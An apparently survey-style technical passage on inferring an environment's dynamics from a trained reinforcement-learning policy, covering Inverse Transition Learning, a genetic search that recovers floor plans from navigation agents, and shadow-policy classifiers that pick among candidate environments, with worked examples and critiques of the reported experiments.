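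Suppose the agent tried the bridge ten times, never took the detour, and got across twice. The crossings alone give an estimate of $p = 0.20$, but at that value the detour is slightly better, so ten choices of the bridge in a row would be surprising. With $\beta = 10$, the likelihood of the choices and crossings together is highest near $p = 0.35$. Without the crossings, it would be highest at $p = 1$, because increasing $p$ always makes the agent more likely to choose the bridge.

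### What a wrong β does

The noisy model's condition contains $\beta$ and the difference in value only as a product. An agent that commits to one route and takes the bridge 83.5% of the time has log-odds of $\log(0.835/0.165) \approx 1.62$. The investigator divides this by her assumed $\beta$ to get the difference in value between the bridge and the detour, then solves for $p$.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Implied advantage of the bridge | Implied $p$ |
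|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.324 | None |
| 8 | 0.203 | 0.675 |
| 10 (true) | 0.162 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.312 |

An investigator who overestimates $\beta$ thinks the agent is more careful than it is. She then attributes its frequent detours to a small difference in value, so she underestimates the bridge's reliability. If she underestimates $\beta$, she overestimates the bridge's reliability.

If she assumes $\beta = 5$, she can at least tell that something is wrong. A perfect bridge is worth 0.9, so its advantage over the detour can't exceed 0.244, and any assumed $\beta$ below about 6.6 requires a larger advantage to match the observed 83.5%. She gets no such warning with $\beta = 8$ or $\beta = 20$, since both fit the 83.5% perfectly.

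More observations don't correct an error in $\beta$. If she estimates the 83.5% from 100 choices and knows the true $\beta$, her standard error on $p$ is about 0.09. Mistaking $\beta = 10$ for $\beta = 8$ shifts her estimate by about twice that much. With 10,000 choices, the standard error falls to 0.009 but the shift stays the same, so she becomes very confident in a wrong estimate.

One alternative is to estimate $\beta$ as well. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) does this for IRL, with a likelihood that depends on both the demonstrator's preferences and their level of expertise. In dynamics inference, a single action probability can't determine both $\beta$ and $p$, but a second one can if the investigator knows how the two situations differ. For example, she might also observe that the agent takes the bridge 70.9% of the time when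 the detour takes three steps. The log-odds of taking the bridge then fall by 0.73, from 1.62 to 0.89, while the detour's value rises by 0.073, from 0.656 to 0.729. She can calculate the detour's value without knowing $p$, and dividing 0.73 by 0.073 gives $\beta = 10$. This assumes that $\beta$ is the same in both situations, which may not be true of a trained policy that met one of them far more often than the other.

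### Inverse Transition Learning

Benac and colleagues avoid $\beta$. Working with medical data, they argue that clinicians often regard several treatments as about equally good without ranking them. If so, how often a clinician picks each treatment carries little information about which is better. Their method, *Inverse Transition Learning* (ITL), therefore uses only which actions the expert takes.

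The method assumes a known reward and discount factor. Benac and colleagues justify this by arguing that doctors can tell good outcomes from bad ones much more easily than they can predict how a body will respond to a drug. Rawat and Rust mention a similar case in sport, a study that inferred professional tennis servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. That study could set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, but it also had to restrict the form of the beliefs.

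ITL also needs recorded next states, so a black-box policy alone isn't enough. These records cover the actions the expert takes, and the expert's choices mostly add information about the actions it avoids.

An action is *valid* in a state if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best action's value, and *invalid* otherwise. Benac and colleagues assume that the expert uses every valid action and no invalid ones. In practice, ITL treats the actions observed in a state as valid and the rest as invalid.

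**Stating the constraints.** The dynamics must separate valid actions from invalid ones and keep valid actions close together:

$$Q^*_T(s,a) - Q^*_T(s,a') \geq \varepsilon \quad \text{for } a \text{ valid and } a' \text{ invalid}$$

$$\big|Q^*_T(s,a) - Q^*_T(s,a')\big| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for } a \text{ and } a' \text{ both valid}$$

This is a stronger assumption than near-optimality. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, we can infer that $p \geq 0.267$ if the agent takes only the bridge, that $p \leq 0.050$ if it takes only the detour, and that $p$ lies between those values if it takes both.

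The extra strength is risky if the agent behaves differently from the model. The noisy agent with $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10$ takes both routes, so ITL would wrongly place $p$ between 0.050 and 0.267. Short records can also mislead ITL. Suppose $p = 0.2$, so both routes are valid, and the agent picks between them by tossing a coin. One time in four, its first three trips all use the same route, and ITL then classes the other route as invalid and derives a false bound on $p$.

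**Linearising.** Because the values inside $Q^*_T$ also depend on $T$, ITL computes the state values once, from a fixed guess of the dynamics and the policy, and holds them constant. If $\tilde V$ denotes these values, the first constraint becomes

$$R(s,a) - R(s,a') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a')\big]\,\tilde V(s') \geq \varepsilon$$

which is linear in $T$. The second changes in the same way.

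**Solving a quadratic program.** Many dynamics satisfy the linear constraints, so ITL picks one close to the recorded frequencies:

$$\min_T \sum_{s,a,s'} N(s,a,s')\,\big[T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\big]^2$$

Here $N$ counts how often each transition occurs in the data, and $\hat T$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, computed after adding 0.001 to every count. For an action the expert never takes, $\hat T$ makes all next states equally likely. A quadratic objective with linear constraints has no false local minima, so standard software can solve it quickly.

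The solution satisfies the linear constraints but may violate the original ones, because $\tilde V$ came from a guess. If it does, ITL recomputes the values from the new dynamics, adds the resulting constraints to the old ones and solves again. It stops when the dynamics satisfy the original constraints in every state in the data.

We can follow this at the river with the ten recorded attempts and two crossings. Suppose first that only $p$ is unknown. The frequencies give $\hat p = 0.20$, which makes the fork worth 0.643 to an agent that keeps trying the bridge. With this value held fixed, the linear constraint requires

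$$0.9\,\big[p + (1-p) \times 0.643\big] - 0.656 \geq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \geq 0.397$$

The program returns $p = 0.397$. This satisfies the original constraint, so ITL stops, even though $p = 0.267$ would have satisfied it with a much smaller change to the estimate from the data. The fixed value of the fork was too low, which made failed crossings look worse than they are, so the program needed a higher $p$ to compensate.

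Suppose the investigator also doesn't know where the detour's first step leads. The agent never took that step, so $N$ is zero for all its transitions, and Benac and colleagues' objective, as written, doesn't penalize changing them. The program can leave $p$ at 0.20 and make the detour worse, for example by having its first step lead back to the fork 82% of the time. The resulting model explains the agent's choice and fits every recorded crossing, but it is badly wrong about the detour, which in fact never fails. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this sort of freedom by calling the problem "underdetermined" by their constraints.

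### The Bayesian version

Because the constraints leave so many possibilities, Benac and colleagues also compute a *posterior distribution*, which describes how probable each possible $T$ is given the data. They start with the usual posterior for unknown frequencies, a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action, then remove all dynamics that violate the constraints. At the river, if only $p$ is unknown, the ten attempts give a posterior with mean 0.20. Removing values of $p$ below 0.267 raises the mean to 0.36.

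The simplest way to sample from such a distribution is rejection sampling, which draws from the original posterior and discards any draw that violates a constraint. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) used this method. In the river example, it would keep 26% of draws. With twenty independent constraints of the same strength, it would keep only about two in a trillion, and in the 2026 experiments it rejected nearly all draws.

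The 2026 version uses *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which treats the current dynamics as the position of a particle and gives the particle a momentum. The particle moves through the space of possible dynamics in many small steps, and the slope of the log-posterior steers it towards more probable regions. If a step violates a constraint, the particle bounces off. With $m$ as the momentum and $\hat n$ as the unit vector perpendicular to the constraint's boundary, the reflected momentum is

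$$m - 2\,(m \cdot \hat n)\,\hat n$$

The sampler starts from the ITL solution, which satisfies the constraints, and works in transformed coordinates so that the probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. It rejects any path that ends outside the permitted region, as between 20% and 60% of paths did.

### How well it works

Benac and colleagues tested both versions in simulated worlds where they knew the true dynamics. One was a $5 \times 5$ gridworld with 25 states and four actions, in which a move goes as intended 80% of the time and slips otherwise. The other ten were random worlds, each with 15 states and five actions. They generated 100 datasets for the gridworld and 50 for each random world, varying how many states the data covered. In the main experiments, the expert had more than one near-optimal action in about 40% of states.

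The table compares the two versions with the MCE baseline, maximum likelihood, and the posterior before anything is removed. "Near-optimal" is the share of states in which planning with the inferred dynamics leads to a near-optimal action. "New reward" is the same share under a reward that the methods didn't see during fitting.

| | Bayesian ITL | ITL | MCE | Maximum likelihood | Unconstrained posterior |
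|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: near-optimal | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Gridworld: new reward | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Gridworld: distance from true dynamics | 159 | 137 | 138 | 141 | 160 |
| Random worlds: near-optimal | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Random worlds: new reward | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Random worlds: distance from true dynamics | 123 | 102 | 111 | 111 | 127 |

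Using the expert's choices clearly helps, but in the gridworld ITL and MCE are about equally good on average. ITL's main advantages there are speed and a better worst case. ITL took 0.32 seconds and MCE took 117 according to the results table, but the text gives 1 second and 137. The Bayesian version took about four hours. Over the worst 1% of datasets, ITL's policies earned an average value of 104 and MCE's earned 56.

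The comparison also favours ITL, because the simulated expert follows ITL's behaviour model. According to the paper's appendix, the datasets include every near-optimal action in each covered state, so ITL never classes a valid action as invalid. A fairer test uses a perfectly optimal expert. ITL and MCE still tie in the gridworld, at 0.68, but ITL leads by 0.78 to 0.46 in the random worlds, so its advantage there doesn't depend on the expert having several near-optimal actions to choose from.

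The medical test used records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions with low blood pressure, about 100,000 transitions. Benac and colleagues sorted patients into 36 states by oxygen, blood pressure, consciousness and kidney function. The four actions were fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both, or neither. An action counted as valid in a state if clinicians used it there at least 5% of the time. Both versions of ITL chose a valid action in every state, while MCE did so in 56% of states and maximum likelihood in 52%.

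A perfect score shows that the solver worked, but not that the inferred physiology is right. Nobody knows the true dynamics of these patients, so the score measures agreement with the clinicians, and ITL's constraints require that agreement wherever there is data.

In a state where clinicians never gave fluids, maximum likelihood makes every next state after fluids equally likely. ITL stays close to this but makes some next states more likely than others, while MCE predicts a single next state with certainty, which Benac and colleagues consider unrealistic. MCE probably does this because its likelihood keeps rising as the predicted outcome of the untried action gets worse, and there are no recorded transitions to counteract this.

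### Better decisions from less accurate dynamics

In the gridworld, the Bayesian version chooses near-optimal actions about twice as often as maximum likelihood, yet its dynamics are further from the truth, at 159 compared with 141. The measure here is *total variation*, which adds up the absolute errors in all the transition probabilities. (The usual definition halves the sum, but the reported totals are too large for that.)

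Total variation counts every error equally, but a decision depends only on which action has the highest value. Suppose the bridge really holds half the time. A model with $p = 0.21$ is off by 0.29, and a model with $p = 1$ is off by 0.5. But a planner using the first model takes the four-step detour, worth 0.656, while a planner using the second takes the bridge, worth 0.818. The less accurate model leads to the better decision because its error doesn't change which route ranks higher. ITL's constraints similarly force the ranking to be right where the expert has acted but leave many individual probabilities wrong.

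That explains how the two measures can disagree, but most of the gap between 159 and 141 comes from scoring individual samples instead of their mean. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which scores 141, is the mean of the unconstrained posterior, whose samples score 160. For an action with no data, the mean spreads its probability evenly over the 25 states, which gives an error of about 1.6 for a typical move. A single sample from this posterior puts almost all its probability on one state, usually the wrong one, for an average error of about 1.9.

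The constraints slightly improve accuracy, lowering the distance from 160 to 159 for the posterior and from 141 to 137 for the single estimate. Decisions improve much more, from 0.38 to 0.78 for the posterior and from 0.37 to 0.65 for the single estimate. The expert's choices contain a lot of information about which action is best but very little about most of the transition probabilities.

Dynamics that get only the order of actions right may fail when the reward changes, because a new reward can change that order. In the random worlds, the Bayesian version falls from 0.75 to 0.38 under a new reward, below the 0.46 of maximum likelihood, which does not account for the expert's competence.

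Benac and colleagues suggest using the posterior to predict such failures. They draw pairs of sampled environments and measure how much value the best policy for one loses in the other. In their simulations, results tended to be worse on tasks with larger losses. But the loss can also be small because strong assumptions make the samples agree. On the intensive-care data, raising $\varepsilon$ from 5 to 10 cut the loss from 2.49 to 0.55, while the share of states in which the policy matched the clinicians' preferred action fell from 0.49 to 0.46.

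## Searching for an environment that obeys known rules

An investigator often knows some of an environment's rules before seeing an agent act in it. For example, a robot can't pass through a wall or jump from one end of a corridor to the other. A *structural constraint* is a rule of this kind that every admissible environment must obey. It restricts the dynamics directly, whereas the constraints in Inverse Transition Learning restrict them only through the values of the agent's actions.

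Such rules can greatly narrow the possible dynamics. Suppose the investigator at the river knows that the world is deterministic, so the bridge either always holds or never does, and $p$ is 0 or 1. If the agent prefers the bridge to a four-step detour, she can conclude that $p = 1$. Without the rule, she could conclude only that $p \geq 0.212$ from the same choice.

### How much the rules remove

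Pan and colleagues applied structural constraints to floor plans on a $7 \times 7$ grid, where an agent can move left, right, up or down, or stay still. There are 245 pairs of a cell and an action, and an unrestricted table of the dynamics has 48 free numbers for each pair, or $48 \times 49 \times 5 = 11{,}760$ in total. The table below shows how many remain as we add rules one at a time.

| Rule added | Environments that remain |
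|---|---|
| None | A continuum with 11,760 dimensions |
| Every action has one certain outcome | $49^{245}$, or about $10^{414}$ |
| No action moves the agent more than one cell | At most $5^{245}$, or about $10^{171}$ |
| A move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, and the goal cell is known | $2^{48}$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |

Once we apply the last rule, we only need to know which of the 48 other cells are walls to work out every transition.

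Pan and colleagues add two rules about buildings. The free cells must be connected, so the agent can get from any one to any other, and walls must be one cell thick, which rules out any $2 \times 2$ block of wall. The outer walls are known and don't count. These rules exclude most of the $2^{48}$ layouts. If we tossed a coin for each cell, an average of about 2.5 free cells would have walls on all four sides, and one is enough to break the connectivity rule.

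A finite set of environments can still contain several that fit the same policy. For example, suppose an agent in a $3 \times 3$ room with the goal in the bottom right corner goes right along the top and bottom rows and down the left and right sides. These moves are optimal whether the centre is free or contains a pillar. Both layouts obey all the rules, so an investigator who sees only these moves can't tell them apart.

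Action probabilities might help her. If the centre is free, an agent halfway down the left side can reach the goal equally quickly by going right or down, so a noisy agent would probably sometimes do each. If there is a pillar in the centre, going right causes a collision. An agent that never goes right therefore gives her some evidence of a pillar, though an agent can also settle on one of two equally good moves by accident.

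### The genetic search

There are far too many layouts to test them all, so Pan and colleagues used a *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on natural selection. They chose it to show that the attack is possible and don't claim it is the best method.

The investigator knows the states, the actions, the reward and how episodes start. She must also know where the goal is, because the search represents a map as a list of zeros and ones for free cells and walls, with no symbol for the goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 for staying in place or hitting an obstacle, and gets 0 otherwise.

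1. Generate a population of random maps that obey the rules.
2. Train a policy in each map and score how well it agrees with the target policy. (The policies trained here are *shadow policies*, which can also help to choose among a fixed list of environments.)
3. Copy the highest-scoring maps unchanged into the next generation.
4. Draw two maps at random and keep the better one as a parent. Do the same again for a second parent.
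5. Combine the parents by cutting both lists at the same two random points. The child takes its middle stretch from the second parent and the rest from the first.
6. Flip each cell of the child between wall and free with probability 0.05.
7. Discard the child if it breaks a rule. Otherwise add it to the next generation, and repeat from step 4 until the generation is full.
8. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of generations, report the map with the highest score.

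Recombination helps if different maps are correct in different parts of the building. It doesn't always work, because a wall beside the goal can change the best route from the other side of the building.

The score of a map with dynamics $T$ is

$$\text{Score}(T) = \sum_{s} \Delta\big(\pi_{\text{target}}(s),\, \pi^*_T(s)\big)$$

where $\pi^*_T$ is the policy trained in that map. For deterministic policies, $\Delta$ is 1 if both policies choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For stochastic policies, $\Delta$ is 1 if the two lists of action probabilities are less than 0.02 apart, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

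Computing the sum is complicated because the agents in the experiment don't receive their position as input. Instead, a distance sensor (LiDAR) gives them the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. To find what the target policy would do in a cell of a proposed map, the investigator can calculate the sensor's readings there and feed them to the policy. If the map is wrong, many of these readings never occurred in training, and the policy may respond to them erratically. This is useful because it lowers the agreement and so counts against the map.

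But the investigator could also be given only the readings that actually occur in the building. She would then hardly need the policy, since each reading already gives the distances to the surrounding walls. Pan and colleagues give their attacker the state space and sum over it, but they don't say whether it contains every conceivable reading or only those from the true map. Their results would be less impressive if it contains only those from the true map.

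### Twenty floor plans

Pan and colleagues generated 20 random floor plans that obeyed the rules and trained two kinds of agent in each. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of every action and picks the one with the highest value, so its policy is deterministic. The other used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly and gives a stochastic policy. The researchers ran the genetic algorithm from eight random starts and kept the highest-scoring map, because such algorithms often get stuck on a solution that no small change improves.

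They compared it with two other searches. Random search generated maps for 5,000 seconds and kept the best. The other search used a reinforcement learning agent that flipped one cell of a guessed map at a time, with the agreement score as its reward. The table gives the share of cells each method correctly classified as wall or free.

| Search method | Deterministic policies | Wrong cells of 49 | Stochastic policies | Wrong cells of 49 |
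|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.31% | 19 | 68.55% | 15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.63% | 9 | 71.42% | 14 |
| Genetic | 89.55% | 5 | 95.83% | 2 |

The genetic search did best on both kinds of policy. It did better on the stochastic ones, as expected, since action probabilities carry more information. The reinforcement learning search did worse on the stochastic policies, perhaps because so few maps came within the 0.02 threshold in any state that it had little reward to learn from.

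These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how well one could do from the rules alone, which Pan and colleagues don't report. Suppose a quarter of the cells are walls. Two unrelated maps would then agree on about 62% of cells by chance, and guessing an empty floor would get 75% right. Random search on deterministic policies would be no better than chance. The genetic search would still be clearly useful, making less than half as many errors as the empty-floor guess with deterministic policies and a sixth as many with stochastic ones. But if only 10% of the cells were walls, the empty-floor guess would get 90% right, slightly more than the genetic search achieved with deterministic policies.

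Pan and colleagues are also slightly unclear about how they picked the maps behind these figures. They say they kept the highest-scoring of the eight runs, which an attacker could do too. But they also call the figures "the best recovery rate", which could mean they chose the most accurate run instead. In that case the results would be too optimistic, because an attacker can't see the accuracy.

Even two wrong cells may matter a lot. A wrong cell in the middle of a room adds a pillar, but a wrong cell in a wall can add or remove a door. The recovery rate counts these errors equally.

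### High agreement with the wrong map

For one example floor plan, Pan and colleagues plotted the population's average score and accuracy in each of the eight runs. Runs with the deterministic agent were more alike than those with the stochastic agent. They also scored higher, which seemed to mean that their maps explained the behaviour better. But the maps from the deterministic agent had only about 70% of their cells right, while some runs with the stochastic agent exceeded 90%.

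Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. Suppose that in some state the target policy goes left or right with probability 0.50 each, and the policy trained in a proposed map does so with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48. The two sets of probabilities are 0.028 apart, so the state counts as a disagreement, although a deterministic version of the test might well have counted it as a match. The stochastic agent's lower scores therefore don't mean that its maps fit worse by a common standard.

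All eight deterministic runs reached similar scores with maps that had about 15 of 49 cells wrong. Guessing an empty floor would have been just as accurate, because 30% of the cells in the floor plan are walls. Mutation explains only a little of this error. It flips about 2.4 cells per child, so the children of two perfect maps would still be about 95% accurate on average. The rest of the error must come from the search or from the evidence.

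Agreement can also be low in the correct map, because there is often more than one best action. In an empty $7 \times 7$ room with the goal in a corner, 36 of the 49 cells have two best actions. If two optimal agents trained in this room and each broke ties at random, they would choose different actions in about 18 cells. Walls reduce the number of ties, and trained networks don't choose randomly between tied actions, but differences unrelated to the floor plan still lower a map's score. An investigator could avoid this by calculating all the best actions in each cell and counting the target's action as a match if it is any of them.

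In an experiment, where the true map is known, an investigator can find out why a recovered map is wrong by comparing the two maps' scores. If the true map scores higher, the search stopped too early, and a longer or better one might find it. If the true map scores the same or lower, more searching won't help, and the investigator needs different evidence or a different score. Pan and colleagues don't report this comparison, so we can't tell which problem caused the five cells that the genetic search got wrong on deterministic policies.

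### When a rule is false

A false rule excludes the true environment, so the search returns the best of the remaining, incorrect ones. Suppose a building contains a lift shaft that fills a $2 \times 2$ block. The rule on wall thickness makes the search discard the correct map. The closest permitted map differs only in having one cell of the shaft open, and the agent's behaviour may fit it almost perfectly.

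A false rule about how movement works can do more damage. Suppose the bridge holds 20% of the time and the agent takes the four-step detour. If the investigator assumes the world is deterministic, she has to conclude that the bridge never holds. On a floor plan, the search would draw a wall across it. That map explains the agent's choice perfectly, but if the detour grows to five steps, the agent will take the bridge that her map shows as blocked.

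She would then at least notice the mistake. If the bridge holds 90% of the time, the same assumption leads her to conclude that it never fails. She won't discover this error from any detour of two or more steps, because the agent prefers the bridge to all of them.

The experiment can't show how often such errors occur, since Pan and colleagues generated the test maps from the same rules that the search used. In a real building, an investigator has to decide how much to rely on rules she isn't sure of. Dropping the rule on wall thickness would allow maps that include the lift shaft, but also many more false maps.

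### The cost of larger maps

The genetic search took 4,511 seconds for deterministic policies and 4,063 for stochastic ones, a little over an hour for a grid of 49 cells. A $14 \times 14$ grid with a known goal has $2^{195}$ layouts, or about $5 \times 10^{58}$, before the building rules exclude any. A genetic search visits only a tiny fraction of them, so its running time needn't grow in proportion to their number. But on the larger grid, training in each map takes longer, a random layout is more likely to break a rule, and each child undergoes more mutations. At a mutation rate of 0.05, a child on the larger grid has about ten flipped cells, and only about one in 23,000 has none, compared with one in 12 on the smaller grid. The investigator would have to lower the mutation rate and probably run many more generations.

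Most of the computation goes into obtaining a policy for every proposed map. If training takes a minute, scoring 10,000 maps one after another takes about a week. Pan and colleagues seem to have been much faster. They limited their reinforcement-learning search to 250,000 steps and 5,000 seconds, which leaves 0.02 seconds per step if it used every step and scored the map at each one. That is too little time to train a network the way they trained the target, whose exploration schedule alone lasted 100,000 steps. They may have used a shortcut, but they don't describe one. They also don't give the population size of the genetic search, so it is hard to estimate how much computation the attack would need on a larger building.

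For a small deterministic grid, ordinary planning could replace training and would be very fast. However, planning gives only the best action for each position, while the stochastic score requires the exact probabilities that a particular network learns from sensor readings.

### Later work

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the floor-plan experiment or extended it to larger maps. A survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning by Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) describes the genetic search and gives Pan and colleagues as its example of an attack on the transition dynamics, but does not test the search again. *PrivORL* (2025), which proposes a way to generate privacy-preserving training data, does not retest it either, but cites Pan and colleagues in arguing that reinforcement learning leaks private information.

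The nearest recent attack, from *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reconstructs an agent's observations and actions from policy gradients, the updates that a robot shares with others during training. Once trained, the attack takes milliseconds per trajectory, but it needs these gradients, which an investigator with only black-box access never sees.

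The genetic search seems to have been reused only once, for a different purpose. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wanted to make an agent forget one of its training environments, and used the search to check whether it had. On a $5 \times 5$ grid, the inferred map had 12 wrong cells before the forgetting and 20 afterwards. Ye and colleagues take the increase as evidence of success, but caution that they didn't intend the search to show what an attacker could achieve.

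If each cell is either wall or free, 12 wrong cells out of 25 is about what coin tosses would give. Twenty wrong is suspiciously bad, because coin tosses would do that badly only about once in 500 attempts, and an attacker who swapped walls and free cells would have 20 right. Ye and colleagues consider an attacker who knows that the agent has learned to do badly in the forgotten environment. They expect the randomness in the agent's actions to hide the layout, but a single grid isn't enough evidence to tell whether it does.

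Accuracy before forgetting may be low because the agent trained in several environments. The search relies on a policy having memorised its training map, and Pan and colleagues expect it to fail almost completely against an agent that has learned to plan in any building. Navigation policies often still don't generalise that well. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) report that these policies tend to overfit to the structure of their training environments. They tested five policies on 1,000 maps from each of four map generators, and how well a policy transferred depended strongly on which generator had produced its training maps. A policy trained on many maps of one type may reveal the type, such as a maze or a sparse layout, without containing enough information to recover any particular floor plan.

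## Choosing among a fixed list of candidate environments

Sometimes an investigator can list every environment a policy might have come from. For example, if a manufacturer sells a robot in six versions, she may want to know which one someone used to train a policy. Such a list, called a *candidate set*, is finite and specifies each environment completely, and she assumes it includes the true one. She then only has to rule out all the candidates but one, instead of constructing an environment from rules as in the floor-plan search.

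### Which lists can be decided

She can find the true environment if every pair of candidates leads to policies that differ on at least one query she can make. At the river, an optimal agent prefers the bridge to a four-step detour if $p$ exceeds 0.212. Querying that choice therefore distinguishes $p = 0.1$ from $p = 0.5$, but not 0.3 from 0.8, because the agent takes the bridge at both 0.3 and 0.8. A two-step detour, with a threshold of 0.474, would separate 0.3 from 0.8. No detour separates 0.5 from 0.9, because at either value an optimal agent prefers the bridge to any detour of two or more steps and a one-step detour to the bridge.

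If each query has two possible answers, $k$ queries have at most $2^k$ combinations of answers, so six candidates need at least three queries, and may need more if the queries are chosen in advance. An agent that crosses the bridge to avoid a four-step detour also crosses it to avoid any longer one, so three detour lengths chosen in advance can produce only four combinations. To separate six candidates at the river this way, the investigator needs five detour lengths, with one threshold between each pair of neighboring candidates. She needs only three queries if she starts with the middle length and uses each answer to choose the next.

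When behaviour is random, the investigator also has to be able to repeat a query. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies how to identify another agent's behaviour from a list of candidates. In one example, an agent plays action C for as long as its partner does. When the partner stops, the agent may switch to action D for good, with probability 0.1 according to one candidate and 0.5 according to the other. Once it has switched, further observation adds nothing, so the observer never learns for certain which candidate is right. An investigator who can reset the black box could watch the switch as often as she liked.

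### Weighing the candidates

For noisy agents, she can use Bayes' rule. If $D$ is the record of states and actions, and $\pi_i$ is the policy that candidate $T_i$ leads to, then

$$P(T_i \mid D) = \frac{P(T_i)\prod_t \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j P(T_j)\prod_t \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $P(T_i)$ is the candidate's prior probability, and the product is the likelihood of the observed actions.

Noise in the agent's choices can let an investigator distinguish candidates that she couldn't tell apart if the agent always took the best route. Suppose the agent commits to one route per trip and has an inverse temperature of $\beta = 10$. It then takes the bridge rather than a four-step detour on 68% of trips if $p = 0.3$ and on 90% if $p = 0.8$. If the investigator starts with equal priors on these two values and sees the agent take the bridge on 18 of 20 trips, her probability for $p = 0.8$ rises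 to 94%.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that if the true behaviour is on the list and every listed behaviour has a positive prior, this rule eventually predicts future actions accurately. It may still fail to identify the true candidate. With an optimal agent and the list {0.3, 0.8}, the investigator would correctly predict "bridge" every time but get no closer to knowing $p$.

The formula treats $\pi_i$ as a single known policy, but training is random. Two runs in the same environment can start from different network weights, see different episodes and end with different policies. Each candidate therefore corresponds to a distribution of policies, which the investigator can approximate by training $J$ of them:

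$$P(D \mid T_i) \approx \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\prod_t \pi_i^{\,j}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

She has to multiply each trained agent's action probabilities across the queries before averaging over agents, because the target keeps the same policy for every query. Suppose one candidate is $p = 0.2$, which is close to the threshold for a four-step detour, and 7 of 10 training runs in it produce an agent that always takes the detour, while the other 3 produce one that always takes the bridge. If the target takes the bridge ten times in a row, the likelihood is 0.3. Averaging the policies first would give $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, and she would wrongly dismiss the candidate.

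Variation between training runs can also make it hard to choose between just two candidates. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that tests whether private documents retrieved by a model were used in its reinforcement learning. On each of two datasets, the experiment compared 50 policies trained with such documents against 50 trained without them. A randomly chosen policy from the first group scored higher than one from the second about 76% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the second group, the audit caught 67% of the first group on one dataset and 60% on the other. The paper attributes the overlap to the signal spreading differently in different training runs. An auditor who had trained only one policy of each kind could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about what distinguishes them.

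### Shadow policies

Pan and colleagues handle this randomness with *shadow policies*, which the investigator trains in each candidate environment to learn what policies from that environment look like. Their method compares the policies' rewards instead of their actions.

1. Train several shadow policies in each candidate, changing only the random seed.
2. Run every shadow policy in every candidate for a number of episodes, and record the mean and variance of its reward per episode. With $N$ candidates, this gives $2N$ numbers per policy.
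3. Fit a classifier that predicts from these numbers where a policy was trained. Pan and colleagues use a linear support vector machine, which separates groups of points with flat boundaries and leaves as wide a margin as it can.
4. Run the target policy in every candidate, compute the same $2N$ numbers, and apply the classifier.

The investigator needs a simulator for each candidate environment. For walking robots, comparing rewards has an advantage over comparing actions, because two policies trained in the same environment may learn different gaits, and their actions could look unrelated even if their rewards are similar. But the mean and variance of the rewards omit most of the policy's behavior.

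Pan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots and a car. They trained policies from 32 seeds in each candidate environment, then used 8 seeds to fit the classifier and the other 24 to test it. The last column of the table is calculated from those numbers.

| Task | What differs between candidates | Candidates | Accuracy | Chance | Policies tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 81.3% | 16.7% | 144 |
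| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner | The same | 6 | 82.3% | 16.7% | 144 |
| Bipedal Walker | "Hull angle speed" | 9 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 216 |
| TORCS, a car-racing simulator | Surface friction | 5 | 94.3% | 20.0% | 120 |

All four results are far above chance, and the classifiers learned from few examples. The Hopper classifier had 48 shadow policies, with 12 numbers for each.

Accuracy depends heavily on how different the candidates are, so the results don't show that racing cars reveal more about their environments than hopping robots do. With 144 test policies, the Hopper's accuracy also has a standard error of about three percentage points, so its difference from Half-Cheetah's isn't meaningful. It is hard to tell how different the Bipedal Walker's candidates were, because Pan and colleagues varied the hull's angle speed, which they list as part of the robot's state, and don't explain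 what physical property this changed.

The averages also hide that some candidates were easier to identify than others, in a similar pattern for Hopper and Half-Cheetah. An investigator should therefore check how often the classifier is right when it returns a particular candidate. If it often mistakes rough joints for weak motors, an answer of "weak motors" is less reliable than the average suggests.

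### Where a policy scores best

Running the target in every candidate and choosing the one where it earns the most reward can fail, as Pan and colleagues show with TORCS. Their candidates ranged from very slippery to very rough surfaces. A policy trained on normal friction performed equally well on normal, rough and very rough surfaces, so they could not tell from its best score which of the three it was trained on.

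A policy can even score highest in an environment it wasn't trained in. In the river example, an agent trained with $p = 0.3$ takes the bridge rather than a four-step detour. Its policy scores 0.730 in that environment and 0.878 in one where $p = 0.8$, because a better bridge helps any agent that crosses it.

It is more informative to compare different policies within the same environment. With the list {0.1, 0.5}, the values are:

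| Policy | Value if $p = 0.1$ | Value if $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the detour (trained with $p = 0.1$) | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Takes the bridge (trained with $p = 0.5$) | 0.474 | 0.818 |

The detour policy scores the same in every candidate environment, so its best score can't be used to identify the environment it comes from. But it scores higher than the bridge policy where $p = 0.1$ and lower where $p = 0.5$. The classifier can use such differences because it has every policy's score in every candidate. For example, a bad score where $p = 0.1$ is evidence that a policy comes from the environment where $p = 0.5$.

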